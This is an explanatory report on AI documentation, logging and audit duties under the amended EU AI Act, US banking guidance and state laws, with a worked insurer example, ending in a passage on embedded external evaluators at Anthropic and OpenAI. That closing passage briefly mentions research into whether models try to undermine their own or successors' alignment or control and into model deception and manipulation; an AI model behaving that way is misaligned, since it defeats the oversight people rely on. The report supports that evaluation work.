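Accounts differ on when the EU adopted the 2026 amendment because the process had several steps. The European Parliament passed its resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), on 16 June. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the Council followed on 29 June and the presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July. The safest date to cite is 8 July because it is the one in the regulation's title.

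The amendment postponed the sections of the Act that contain Articles 11, 12, 18, 19 and 26. Article 72, on monitoring, is in a later chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026, but it and the incident-reporting duty will have little practical effect before December 2027. Some online copies of the law are out of date. For example, one page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 19.

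If a system was already on the market before the duties start in December 2027, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as the amendment is also known, one lawful sale before the start date exempts later copies of the same type and model. If the software company had sold a single copy of its pricing model in the EU on 1 December 2027, it could go on selling that type and model for years without these duties.

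To use this exemption, a company has to show when it made the first sale and that the design hasn't changed significantly since. It would struggle to do this without a dated copy of the original design and a complete set of change records. The exemption also gives companies a reason to put off significant improvements, because these would bring the system under the Act.

### What the provider has to write down

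Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation that shows the system complies and gives authorities the information they need to check this. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents under nine headings. The software company would have to describe the pricing model's purpose, its versions and how they relate to earlier ones, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. It would also have to document the training data, the risk management system and the measures for human oversight.

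The requirements on testing are more specific. The company must keep its test logs, and the people responsible must date and sign every test report. The company must also state how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people customers will use it on, and explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. An overall accuracy figure would therefore not be enough, but the Act doesn't set a minimum sample size for any group or require a margin of error.

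The documentation must also describe relevant changes "made by the provider" throughout the system's life, which leaves out changes the deployer makes. If the insurer's Irish staff adjusted a setting that the software company lets customers control, as the claims staff did in August 2026, the provider's file wouldn't have to mention it. The automatic log might show the new value, but no article discussed here requires the deployer to record why it changed an ordinary setting, what tests it ran or who approved the change.

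The insurer would have to write one document of its own before using the model. Article 27 requires deployers of life and health insurance pricing systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, including who might be harmed and what the company will do if they are. The amended text lets a deployer reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment. The rights assessment is a plan and doesn't record whether anyone followed it.

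A provider may also decide that a system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example because the system performs only a minor task. The provider then has to document that assessment before the system goes on the market, and authorities can ask to see it. The amendment shortened the public registration entry for such systems but kept the duty to document the assessment.

Small companies may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, and the amendment extends this option to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. The European Union requires outside assessors to accept the form but sets no deadline for the Commission to produce it.

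### Ten years of documents and six months of logs

A provider must keep its technical documentation, its quality management documentation and any decisions by outside assessors for ten years after the system goes on the market. *Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires each member state to decide how authorities can still get these documents if the provider goes bankrupt or closes within that time.

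The Act requires logs to be kept for a minimum of only six months, one-twentieth as long as the provider's documentation of the system, although the log is usually better evidence of what happened. Suppose the software company puts the pricing model on the market on 1 March 2028 and the model sets a customer's premium the same day. A year later, the customer learns that a colleague of the same age and in similar health pays half as much. The software company must keep the model's documentation until March 2038, but it and the insurer may have been free to delete the log of her application in September 2028. If they did, an investigator could find out how the model was supposed to set prices but not what it did with her answers.

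Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, subject to other laws, especially on data protection. Providers have the same duty. Privacy is a good reason for a shorter period, since a log of pricing decisions can contain thousands of people's health details. But a life insurance policy can last for decades, so six months would be hard to defend for a pricing model. The insurer could reasonably keep a reduced version of each entry for six years, the usual limit for contract claims in Ireland, and delete the rest much sooner.

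Financial companies follow a different rule. The insurer keeps its logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, and that law may require it to keep them for longer. It also counts as meeting the Act's monitoring duty if it complies with the governance rules in financial law. This avoids two filing systems, but an auditor would have to check both laws to find out what the insurer should have kept.

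The duty covers only logs under a company's control. If the software company sent applicants' letters to another firm's language model, that firm might delete its record of the exchange after 30 days, and Article 19 wouldn't require it to keep the record longer. The software company should therefore store its own copy of what it sent and received.

A written retention policy is not enough to meet these duties. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that most mid-sized companies have such a policy but often can't prove that it covers the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The article was written for the old 2026 deadline, but the weakness will be the same in 2027. The insurer could test itself by picking a decision from five months ago and timing how long staff take to find its log entry.

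### What Article 12 leaves open

The Act is much less specific about what a log should contain. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires the recorded events to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

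The provider has to work out what every other record should contain. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, do this for software that screens job applicants. Working with developers and compliance staff at a bank, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist of requirements, each with guiding questions for the people building the system. They chose a difficult case, in which the software relies on another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist.

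The paper divides screening into five stages. The software extracts facts from each CV (parsing), turns them into lists of numbers that it can compare with the job description, scores each applicant, and ranks the applicants for a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision from the shortlist. For each stage, the table gives an example of what a log could contain and what a reader could learn from it.

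| Stage | Possible log entry | What a reader could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Jobs and dates extracted from the CV | Whether the software misread a CV with two columns |
| Conversion to numbers | Version of the model that did the conversion | Whether all applicants went through the same version |
| Scoring | Score, exact prompt and model settings | Whether the same CV would get a similar score again |
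| Shortlisting | Cut-off, and each applicant's place in the ranking | How many people fell just below the line |
| Final decision | Recruiter's name and which applications they opened | Whether anyone looked beyond the shortlist |

Article 12 doesn't mention any of these entries. A provider could log only "applicant 4117, score 61, not shortlisted" and argue that this is enough to monitor the system. If the software had read twelve years of experience as two, nobody could discover the error from that entry. An authority could reply that a misread CV puts the applicant's right to equal treatment at risk, so the extraction is an event the article covers. The authority's reading seems better, but a provider can't be sure until the standards on logging are final or an authority decides a case.

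Guiding questions help because a team has to discuss each one and can write down its answer, including its reasons for leaving something out. But the team can't learn from them whether an authority will accept the answer. Punzi and colleagues developed the toolkit with a single bank and leave empirical evaluation for future work, so it is too early to say whether it helps teams produce better logs.

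The firm that sells the recruitment software is responsible for showing that the whole system complies, but if it uses another company's model, it may not know how that model was trained or tested. According to Punzi and colleagues, the software firm then can't collect the evidence it needs, the employer struggles to oversee the system properly, and the applicant suffers as a result.

The amended Article 25 requires a company that supplies an AI model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. A breach can now lead to a fine. A small software firm may still find it hard to get a large model developer to negotiate, and the Act does not list the documents that the agreement must include.

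### Monitoring after sale and quality management

Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, a provider must collect, document and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must base this work on a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation.

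The ten-year rule clearly covers the monitoring plan, but Article 18 doesn't separately list the readings the provider collects under that plan. An authority could therefore find a good plan in 2035 but no readings from 2029. A careful provider will keep the readings for as long as it keeps the plan.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these monitoring plans. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a template, due by 2 September 2027. The recitals call the template voluntary and say that this lets providers fit the monitoring to their own organisation. Article 72 doesn't include the word "voluntary", and it refers to "using the template" when a provider adds the plan to one it already has under product safety or financial law. The guidance will have to clarify whether the template is voluntary. Providers of systems for the listed uses will have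 just three months to adapt their plans to the guidance.

In October 2026 the European standards bodies published one of the standards that providers need, EN 18286, on quality management systems for the AI Act. It supports Article 17, which requires providers to have written procedures for matters such as testing, data management, system changes, incident reporting and record-keeping, and to state which managers and staff are responsible. This quality-management documentation describes how the company works. An authority needs it alongside the technical documentation for a particular system to tell whether a missing test report was a single lapse or the result of having no procedure.

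A provider that follows a European standard can be legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but only once the Commission has listed the standard in the Official Journal. A certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give this presumption. The amendment also makes a provider's size relevant to how it meets Article 17, but even a small company must be rigorous enough to ensure that its system complies.

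### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind a chatbot, have had their own documentation duties since 2 August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives them a standard form covering the model's architecture, release date, permitted uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. A company that signs the code's transparency chapter agrees to update the form when the model changes and to keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market.

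Companies that build on the model get only the parts of the form they need to understand its abilities and limits, normally within 14 days of asking for more information. Authorities can request further details, including how much computing power the training took. Some secrecy is reasonable because a full account of the training would help competitors, but it leaves open the gap that Punzi and colleagues describe. For example, a recruitment firm may need to know whether the developer tested the model for bias against older applicants, and the standard form may not include this.

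Providers of the most capable models keep more records. Those that sign the code's safety chapter must keep records of their evaluations and safety measures for ten years, and documentation of serious incidents for at least five. The Commission has been able to enforce the law behind the code since August 2026. A company may refuse to sign, but it must then persuade the AI Office that its own method of showing compliance is good enough.

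### Did the EU only buy time?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment's changes are more cosmetic than real. In her view, the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU should have reduced those demands instead of merely postponing them. She counts the delay for the listed uses as seventeen months, but 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 is sixteen months.

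The charge is largely accurate for record-keeping, because the amendment left Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 unchanged. Providers will still have to keep the same documents for ten years, and deployers' logs will be as loosely defined in 2027 as they would have been in 2026. The substantive changes are the simplified form for smaller companies, the looser template for monitoring plans and the stronger duties on suppliers, which add to some companies' burden. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit record-keeping duties for regulated products, such as lifts or toys, if other EU laws already protect people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

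The European Union says it delayed the rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and applying the rules anyway would have made compliance much more expensive. For example, without a standard on logging, every provider would have had to guess in August 2026 what Article 12 required it to record, and many would have had to rebuild their systems when the standard appeared. Someone who thinks the duties are reasonable could still support the delay for this reason.

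More time helps only if the missing standards and guidance arrive. The quality-management standard has arrived, but the European logging standard is due in May 2027, the guidelines on combining the Act with product law in August 2027, and the monitoring guidance in September 2027. The Commission had proposed to start the countdown to the duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with the present dates as a final limit. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, so companies can plan, but the duties will now begin even if the standards are late again.

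The delay also has a lasting effect because existing systems are exempt. A recruitment system that goes on sale in the extra sixteen months can stay outside these rules until its design changes significantly, even if it is still rejecting applicants in 2029. Without the delay, its provider would have had to document it and its users would have had to keep logs.

### US banks: from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

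American banks had official guidance on model records long before Europe had an AI law. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risk of relying on a faulty or misused model. It is usually called SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the handbook that examiners had used to apply the old guidance.

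| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works, its limits and its key assumptions | "Adequate" |
| Inventory | Models in use, in development or recently retired | Models in use or in development |
| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned, but the definition of a model was broad | Excluded |
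| Failure to follow the guidance | Examiners could criticise the bank | No criticism for that alone |

The documentation section of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is two sentences long. It says that adequate documentation supports good risk management and helps a bank continue operating, follow up recommendations and exceptions, and repair faulty models. Other sections say that a bank checking whether a model is soundly designed should document the main choices and assumptions, and that a bank customising a vendor's model should document and justify the adjustments. The insurer's August cut-off was an adjustment of this kind, so a bank that followed the guidance would have recorded the reason for it, which the EU's Annex IV doesn't require of a deployer.

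The agencies argue that banks and models differ too much for one set of practices. A model that approves mortgages needs much more documentation than one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch on Friday. Under the new guidance, a bank that judges a model immaterial only has to list it and watch for changes that would make it more important. That leaves staff more time for the models that could do serious harm. The old guidance wasn't binding law either, but examiners could treat it almost as if it were, which encouraged banks to write documents for examiners instead of for the model's users. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

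The case against is that documentation is easy to cut, because the staff who write it already know the model and it mainly helps other people later. SR 11-7 acknowledged this and told banks to give developers incentives to document their models. An examiner who finds sparse documentation now has no agreed standard to cite. The bank also decides which models are immaterial, and nobody can check that decision without good records. Dropping retired models from the inventory is also a loss, because customers often dispute a decision after the bank has replaced the model that made it.

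Banks still have some firm obligations. The Federal Reserve notes that examiners can act on violations of law and on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. Federal rules on equal credit require lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. This period applies even if a bank classifies its model as immaterial.

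Leaving the level of detail to the bank is defensible, but excluding generative and agentic AI is harder to justify. The agencies excluded these systems because they are new and changing fast, and told banks to apply their own risk management to them. But a fast-changing system needs a better record of its versions and tests than a stable one. A bank that replaces a traditional credit model with an AI agent moves to a technology that is harder to reconstruct afterwards and falls outside the only federal guidance on model documentation. The agencies said in April that they planned to request information from the public about banks' use of AI, including agents. The request could lead to something better, but would not itself impose any duties.

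### The US states

California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the redacted text for five years. The law has no similar retention rule for the test results behind the published claims. But it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a prudent developer will keep those results in case it has to defend what it published.

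As first passed, New York's RAISE Act required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. This year's amendments replaced that duty with less strict rules, close to California's. The change made the two states' requirements more consistent for developers, but the public lost a record that would have let an expert repeat a test instead of reading a summary of it.

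California's employment rules cover far more organisations. Since October 2025, employers with at least five staff have had to keep job applications, selection criteria and automated-decision data for four years from the date of the record or the decision, whichever is later. Automated-decision data include the system's inputs and outputs for each applicant, and any data used to customise the system for that employer. An employer that uses the same recruitment software in Dublin and Los Angeles could therefore have to keep its logs for at least six months in Dublin and four years in Los Angeles. The four-year period covers the three years that workers normally have to file a discrimination complaint with the state. The rules also make evidence of bias testing relevant when an employer defends itself, including how recent and thorough the tests were and what the employer did about the results.

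Texas's AI law, which has applied since January 2026, doesn't require private companies to keep a general set of AI records, but after a complaint the attorney general can demand information from a developer or deployer. This information includes the system's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its inputs and outputs, the metrics used to evaluate it, its known limitations, and how the company monitors it after release. For several of these items, a "high-level" description is enough. The attorney general can also ask for other relevant documents that are reasonably necessary for the investigation.

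A company without dated records would have to write its answers after the complaint arrived, and its account of known limitations would be especially hard to believe. The Texas law rewards companies that have such records. It gives them 60 days to correct a violation if they document the correction, and offers them a defence if they find a problem through their own testing or substantially follow NIST's risk framework for AI.

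Colorado passed the broadest of these laws in 2024 but never put it into effect. It would have required deployers to assess the impact of high-risk systems and keep the assessments for at least three years after they last used the system. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the law with a narrower one that applies from 1 January 2027. The new version drops the impact assessments, so it doesn't require companies to record beforehand whom their systems might harm. It mainly requires them to tell people when an automated tool influences an important decision about them, such as a job or a loan. Developers and deployers must keep records of their compliance for at least three years, which can show whether a rejected applicant received the required notice.

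## How do managers, auditors and customers use the records?

A company can be legally required to keep a log for six months, but that doesn't ensure anyone reads it. At the insurer, staff will read the records most often, usually to settle an argument or find out what a colleague decided last month. Auditors and customers will use them less often and trust them less.

### Settling arguments

Suppose that in June 2027 the software company reports that the claims model is 94 per cent accurate, while the insurer's analyst puts it at 91 per cent. The records show that the company tested version 4.3, which the insurer hasn't installed, on claims that handlers had labelled as soon as the claims closed. The analyst tested version 4.2 on claims labelled after 90 days, when more fraud had been found. Both figures may be right, but neither helps the insurer decide whether to install version 4.3. For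 that, someone has to run both versions on the same labelled claims.

Some disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the figures. In the original baseline test, 100 of the model's 160 errors were needless reviews and 60 were risky fast payments. Suppose a new cut-off table would also cause 160 errors, keeping accuracy at 92 per cent, but 70 would be needless reviews and 90 would be risky fast payments. The claims manager prefers the new table because fewer customers would wait, and the head of risk prefers the old one because fewer frauds would get through.

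More measurement won't settle this, so someone has to decide. The decision log should record the decision, the reason for it, who made it and the objection they overruled. If a customer later complains about a delay, the insurer's lawyers can see whether managers had considered such delays or overlooked them.

### Handovers and the power to stop

When an analyst takes over the model, a one-page list of open items is more useful on the first morning than a year of well-kept entries. The analyst can look up the model's history but needs to be told what is unfinished, such as an alert that reopens if the next reading is low, a temporary cut-off that expires on Monday, or a question the software company hasn't answered.

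Staff also need to know who may stop the model. In March 2027 the analyst lost most of a day waiting for the claims manager's decision, which the insurer could prevent with a short table:

| Action | Who may take it | Deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a change that has broken one of its conditions | Analyst on duty | Any other analyst |
| Send one group of claims to handlers | Claims manager | Head of claims analysis |
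| Send every claim to handlers | Claims manager or head of risk | Operations director |
| Restart the model | Head of risk, after seeing test results | Operations director |

The partial stop matters because a full stop is so disruptive. The model normally sends only a fifth of claims to handlers, so switching it off would give them five times as much work, and most customers would wait longer. A manager who could only stop everything would hesitate to do so for a fault that affects 100 telephone claims a week. Restarting has its own row because whoever stopped the model will be tempted to restart it too soon as the backlog grows.

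### How people write and use documentation

These uses depend on busy people filling in the records. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Amy Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer questions based on datasheets about data they worked with. The practitioners' usual documentation was improvised and short-sighted. They struggled to write for readers they didn't know, and tended not to connect the questions with the possible harms they were meant to reveal. They wanted documentation that fitted into their existing tools and was automated as far as possible.

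Nadia Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022). Many of the problems they found arose when one team handed work to another, for example when data scientists passed a model to software engineers without writing down what data it required. The insurer's currency fault in March was similar, because nobody had written down which programs sent amounts to the model.

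People also tend to leave the harder fields blank. *What's documented in AI?* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. People filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. A customer deciding whether to rely on a model probably needs the limitations and evaluation sections most.

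Some evidence suggests that documentation helps those who read it. In a 2021 experiment, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven of them also had a datasheet. They opened it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The groups were small, and noticing a problem in an experiment is easier than delaying a product because of it.

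Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2025). They found obstacles including weak incentives, too few resources, poor communication within organisations and poor integration with daily work. For the insurer, this suggests that software should fill in versions, times and hashes, so that staff complete only the fields that need judgement, such as the reason for a change. The insurer should also name a reader for each of those fields, because people soon stop writing carefully if nobody reads what they write.

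### What a board needs

The claims platform writes about 52,000 routing entries a year, and no director will read them. Directors need to know which risks are growing, who last checked the controls, and what they have to decide. Gomez and colleagues give an example risk register for a frontier developer, with fields for each risk's rating, trend and last assessment date. The date is missing for three of the five risks, including one of the three with the highest rating. A board that noticed this could ask for an audit of that highly rated risk first.

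The insurer's page for its board in April 2027 might look like this:

| Risk | Rating and trend | Last independent check | Decision for the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing delays payments | High, rising: 105 telephone claims delayed in March | Head of risk, April 2027 | Whether to pay for daily checks of each claims channel |
| Fraud among fast-paid claims | Medium, trend unknown | Never | Whether to accept the blind spot or pay for a larger sample |
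| Supplier changes the model unannounced | Medium, steady | Internal audit, January 2027 | None |

"Trend unknown" is a useful entry, since a manager under pressure to look in control might have written "steady".

Gomez and colleagues propose recording each audit finding with its rating, impact, recommendation, management's response and owner. In their example, the company had deleted conversation data under its normal retention rules before investigators could use it. The auditor recommends keeping flagged conversations longer, for example 90 days. Management's response and a due date belong beside the finding because otherwise the same finding can come back every year.

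A summary can be wrong, or can describe a control that nobody operates. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at Equifax, a credit reference agency that had risk registers and incident policies but left known security flaws unpatched. To check a summary, the insurer's directors could pick one figure each quarter, such as the 105 delayed claims, and ask to see the log entries behind it. If staff need three weeks to find them, the directors have reason to doubt the other figures too.

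### Testing 25 changes

The insurer requires someone to approve every production change before it takes effect. In early 2028, an auditor wants to know whether staff followed this rule throughout 2027.

An auditor would be mistaken to start with the change log, because it may not include every change. Suppose the log has 388 entries, and its software cannot save one without an approval. Every entry the auditor samples will pass a check for approval. If staff made 12 other changes without opening an entry, as someone might have done with the water-damage cut-off in August 2026, the auditor cannot find them by sampling the log.

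The auditor therefore starts with the serving system, which is the platform that runs the model. Every routing entry includes hashes of the model, prompt and settings that the platform had loaded, so a new hash between one claim and the next marks a change. The auditor lists all 400 changes found this way, draws 25 at random and looks for an approval of each one. Four of the 25 might look like this:

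| Change in the routing log | Approval found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:00: new claims form | 2 March, for the same version | Pass |
| 8 June, 23:30 UTC: new prompt | 9 June, 00:10 British Summer Time | Pass: the approval came 20 minutes earlier |
| 12 August, 10:15: new cut-off table | 13 August, 09:00 | Fail, unless it followed the emergency procedure |
| 4 October, 14:00: new filter | 1 October, for a file with a different hash | Fail: nobody approved this version |

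The auditor has to decide what counts as a failure before drawing the sample, for the same reason the insurer sets its alert thresholds in advance. Approval times should come from the approval software, since an approver who types in the date can backdate the approval.

If all 25 changes pass, the auditor still can't conclude that staff followed the rule every time. If the true failure rate were 11.3 per cent, the chance of drawing 25 good changes would be 0.887^25, or about 5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate could therefore be as high as about 11 per cent, or more than 40 unapproved changes out of 400. For a large number of changes, the upper limit when none of the sample fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the sample size. The auditor would need 59 changes without a failure to bring the limit down to 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it down to 1 per cent. If one of the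 25 fails, the limit rises to nearly 18 per cent, so the auditor shouldn't dismiss the failure as a one-off without finding its cause.

A sample of 25 also has only a 54 per cent chance of including any of the 12 unrecorded changes. A program that compares the whole routing log with the change log would find all 12 within minutes. The auditor can then use the sample to check what the program can't, such as whether the approver saw the test results and whether those tests covered telephone claims.

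Checking in the opposite direction, from the change log to the platform, shows whether staff released what the manager had approved. Neither check reveals a change that someone made and reversed before the next claim arrived, or one that a supplier made to a model on the supplier's own servers.

### Evidence for auditing a frontier developer

Gomez and colleagues set out what an internal auditor at a frontier AI company would need to see. Their table has 13 kinds of evidence across five phases of a system's life, each with an example of a test. These are eight of them:

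| Phase | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Safety framework | Find documented cases where it stopped or changed a release |
| Governance | Unredacted board and committee minutes | Check whether any release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns |
| Data | Filtering logs | Confirm that filters removed known kinds of harmful content |
| Development | Saved model weights | Check cryptographically that the released version is the one that passed safety tests |
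| Development | Change logs for code and settings | Look for unauthorised or undocumented changes |
| Before release | Full reports from staged attacks on the model | Check that fixes address the cause and not only the prompts used |
| After release | Security and usage logs | Investigate attacks that the company blocked |
| After release | Incident reports | Verify that each incident led to a suitable response |

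The tests are good because a company can fail most of them. A company can write a strict safety framework quickly, but it can't easily invent a documented case where the framework delayed a release. If there are no such cases, the framework may be ineffective, or the company may have had no reason to delay anything. The test of change logs has the same weakness as the insurer's test. An auditor who reads only the code repository's history will miss a setting that someone changed directly on the live system, so this test should also start with the live system.

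Audit results go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues put the time between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a company with annual audits would release about three models between audits. They suggest annual audits for stable matters such as board oversight, more frequent audits for the riskiest areas, and rapid reviews of six to eight weeks after an incident. Automated checks could run continuously on logs and access controls.

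Internal auditors report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check, and they can see secrets that a company would hesitate to show outsiders. But an auditor recruited from the safety team might end up judging a control they designed, so Gomez and colleagues want a waiting period first. Verma and colleagues also note that the public doesn't see internal audits as independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results. A company can hire outside specialists to work under its own chief auditor, which Gomez and colleagues consider the best balance between independence, expertise and security.

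### Sixty-six checks for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act is often vague about what would count as proof, which can leave assessors unsure how to check a system against it. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) turn the Act's duties into 11 broad requirements, 48 narrower ones and 66 verification activities. They label each activity as a control, which checks a process or safeguard, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. They also note whether it concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

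On human oversight, for example, the assessor confirms that an operator can take over from the system at any time. On robustness, the assessor checks whether the provider tested the system under extreme loads and whether its confidence scores match its real accuracy. On record-keeping, the assessor looks for operational logs, version histories, links from each model to its data, and rules on deletion.

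Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests. This partly reflects the Act, which regulates documentation and management as much as performance. Even some of the tests check only whether the provider has done something. For example, an assessor could complete the test on staged attacks by reading a report that such attacks took place. The assessor would have to repeat a few of the attacks to learn whether the system resists them.

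Buscemi and colleagues try out their list on software that the Swedish lorry maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. Some entries describe what the team has done, such as testing the software with simulated attacks. Others are instructions, such as to ensure that a simpler system takes over if the model fails. The case therefore shows that the list can be applied to a real product, but not whether the product would pass. The list is a useful starting point for an assessor, who should add columns for each check's result and the evidence behind it.

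### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Many suppliers answer customers' questions about control by sending a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. These requirements include risk assessment, internal audits and the correction of faults. An outside certification body first reviews the documents, then uses interviews and samples of records to check whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

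A certificate is better evidence than a supplier's assurance that it takes AI seriously, because an outsider has examined the management system and found it good enough. But the standard sets no minimum accuracy for models, and the certification body doesn't have to test any models. A company could have an excellent approval procedure and still approve a poor model, as long as it set a low target and documented the decision. Buscemi and colleagues describe the standard's requirements as process-oriented and point out that it has no verification procedures specific to the AI Act.

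Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had gained this certificate. In August that year, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse. A management system should help a company find and correct such faults, but it can't guarantee that none will occur.

The insurer should check the scope of the software company's certificate, which may cover only one product or office and leave out the claims model. It should also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the standard's controls and explains any it has left out. Neither document gives the accuracy of version 4.2 on water-damage claims, so the insurer also needs a test report. Software firms often have a SOC 2 Type 2 report as well, in which an auditor describes tests of their controls over several months and any failures. It shows better than a certificate whether the controls worked, though most of them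 concern security.

### What the insurer's own customer can learn

The woman with the burst pipe wants to know why she waited seven weeks, and she has no use for a certificate or a routing log. With good records, the claims manager could have written to her: "On 17 August we made our fraud check for water damage stricter. Nobody had approved the change or tested its effect on honest customers. Under the old setting, we would have paid you in two days."

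Someone has to rerun her claim with the old cut-off to write the last sentence. Suppose the claim scored 55. The old cut-off was 70 and the new one is 40, so it went to review only because of the change. The letter leaves out these numbers because they could help fraudsters. If she doesn't believe the explanation, she can complain to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can require the insurer to hand over its records. The ombudsman can check the numbers without publishing them.

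### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two frontier developers have begun a similar arrangement, letting outsiders examine records that the companies won't publish. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an AI testing organisation wants this. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. The problem behind July's attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such tests couldn't have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

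In October 2026 Anthropic gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and about the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team | An agreed scope for each organisation |
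| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Apollo may talk freely only to approved staff |
| Company's power over reports | No veto, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | It can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Right to comment on limits | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

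The article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can have removed.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

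Critics consider the pilot too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of organisations but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise.

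The restriction on conversations is serious. Documents can show evaluators how OpenAI designed a control, but evaluators often need to talk to the people who operate it to learn whether they skip it when a deadline is near. Employees may be less willing to admit skipping a control if they need approval to talk to evaluators or if their employer hears about the conversation.

### Independence and confidentiality

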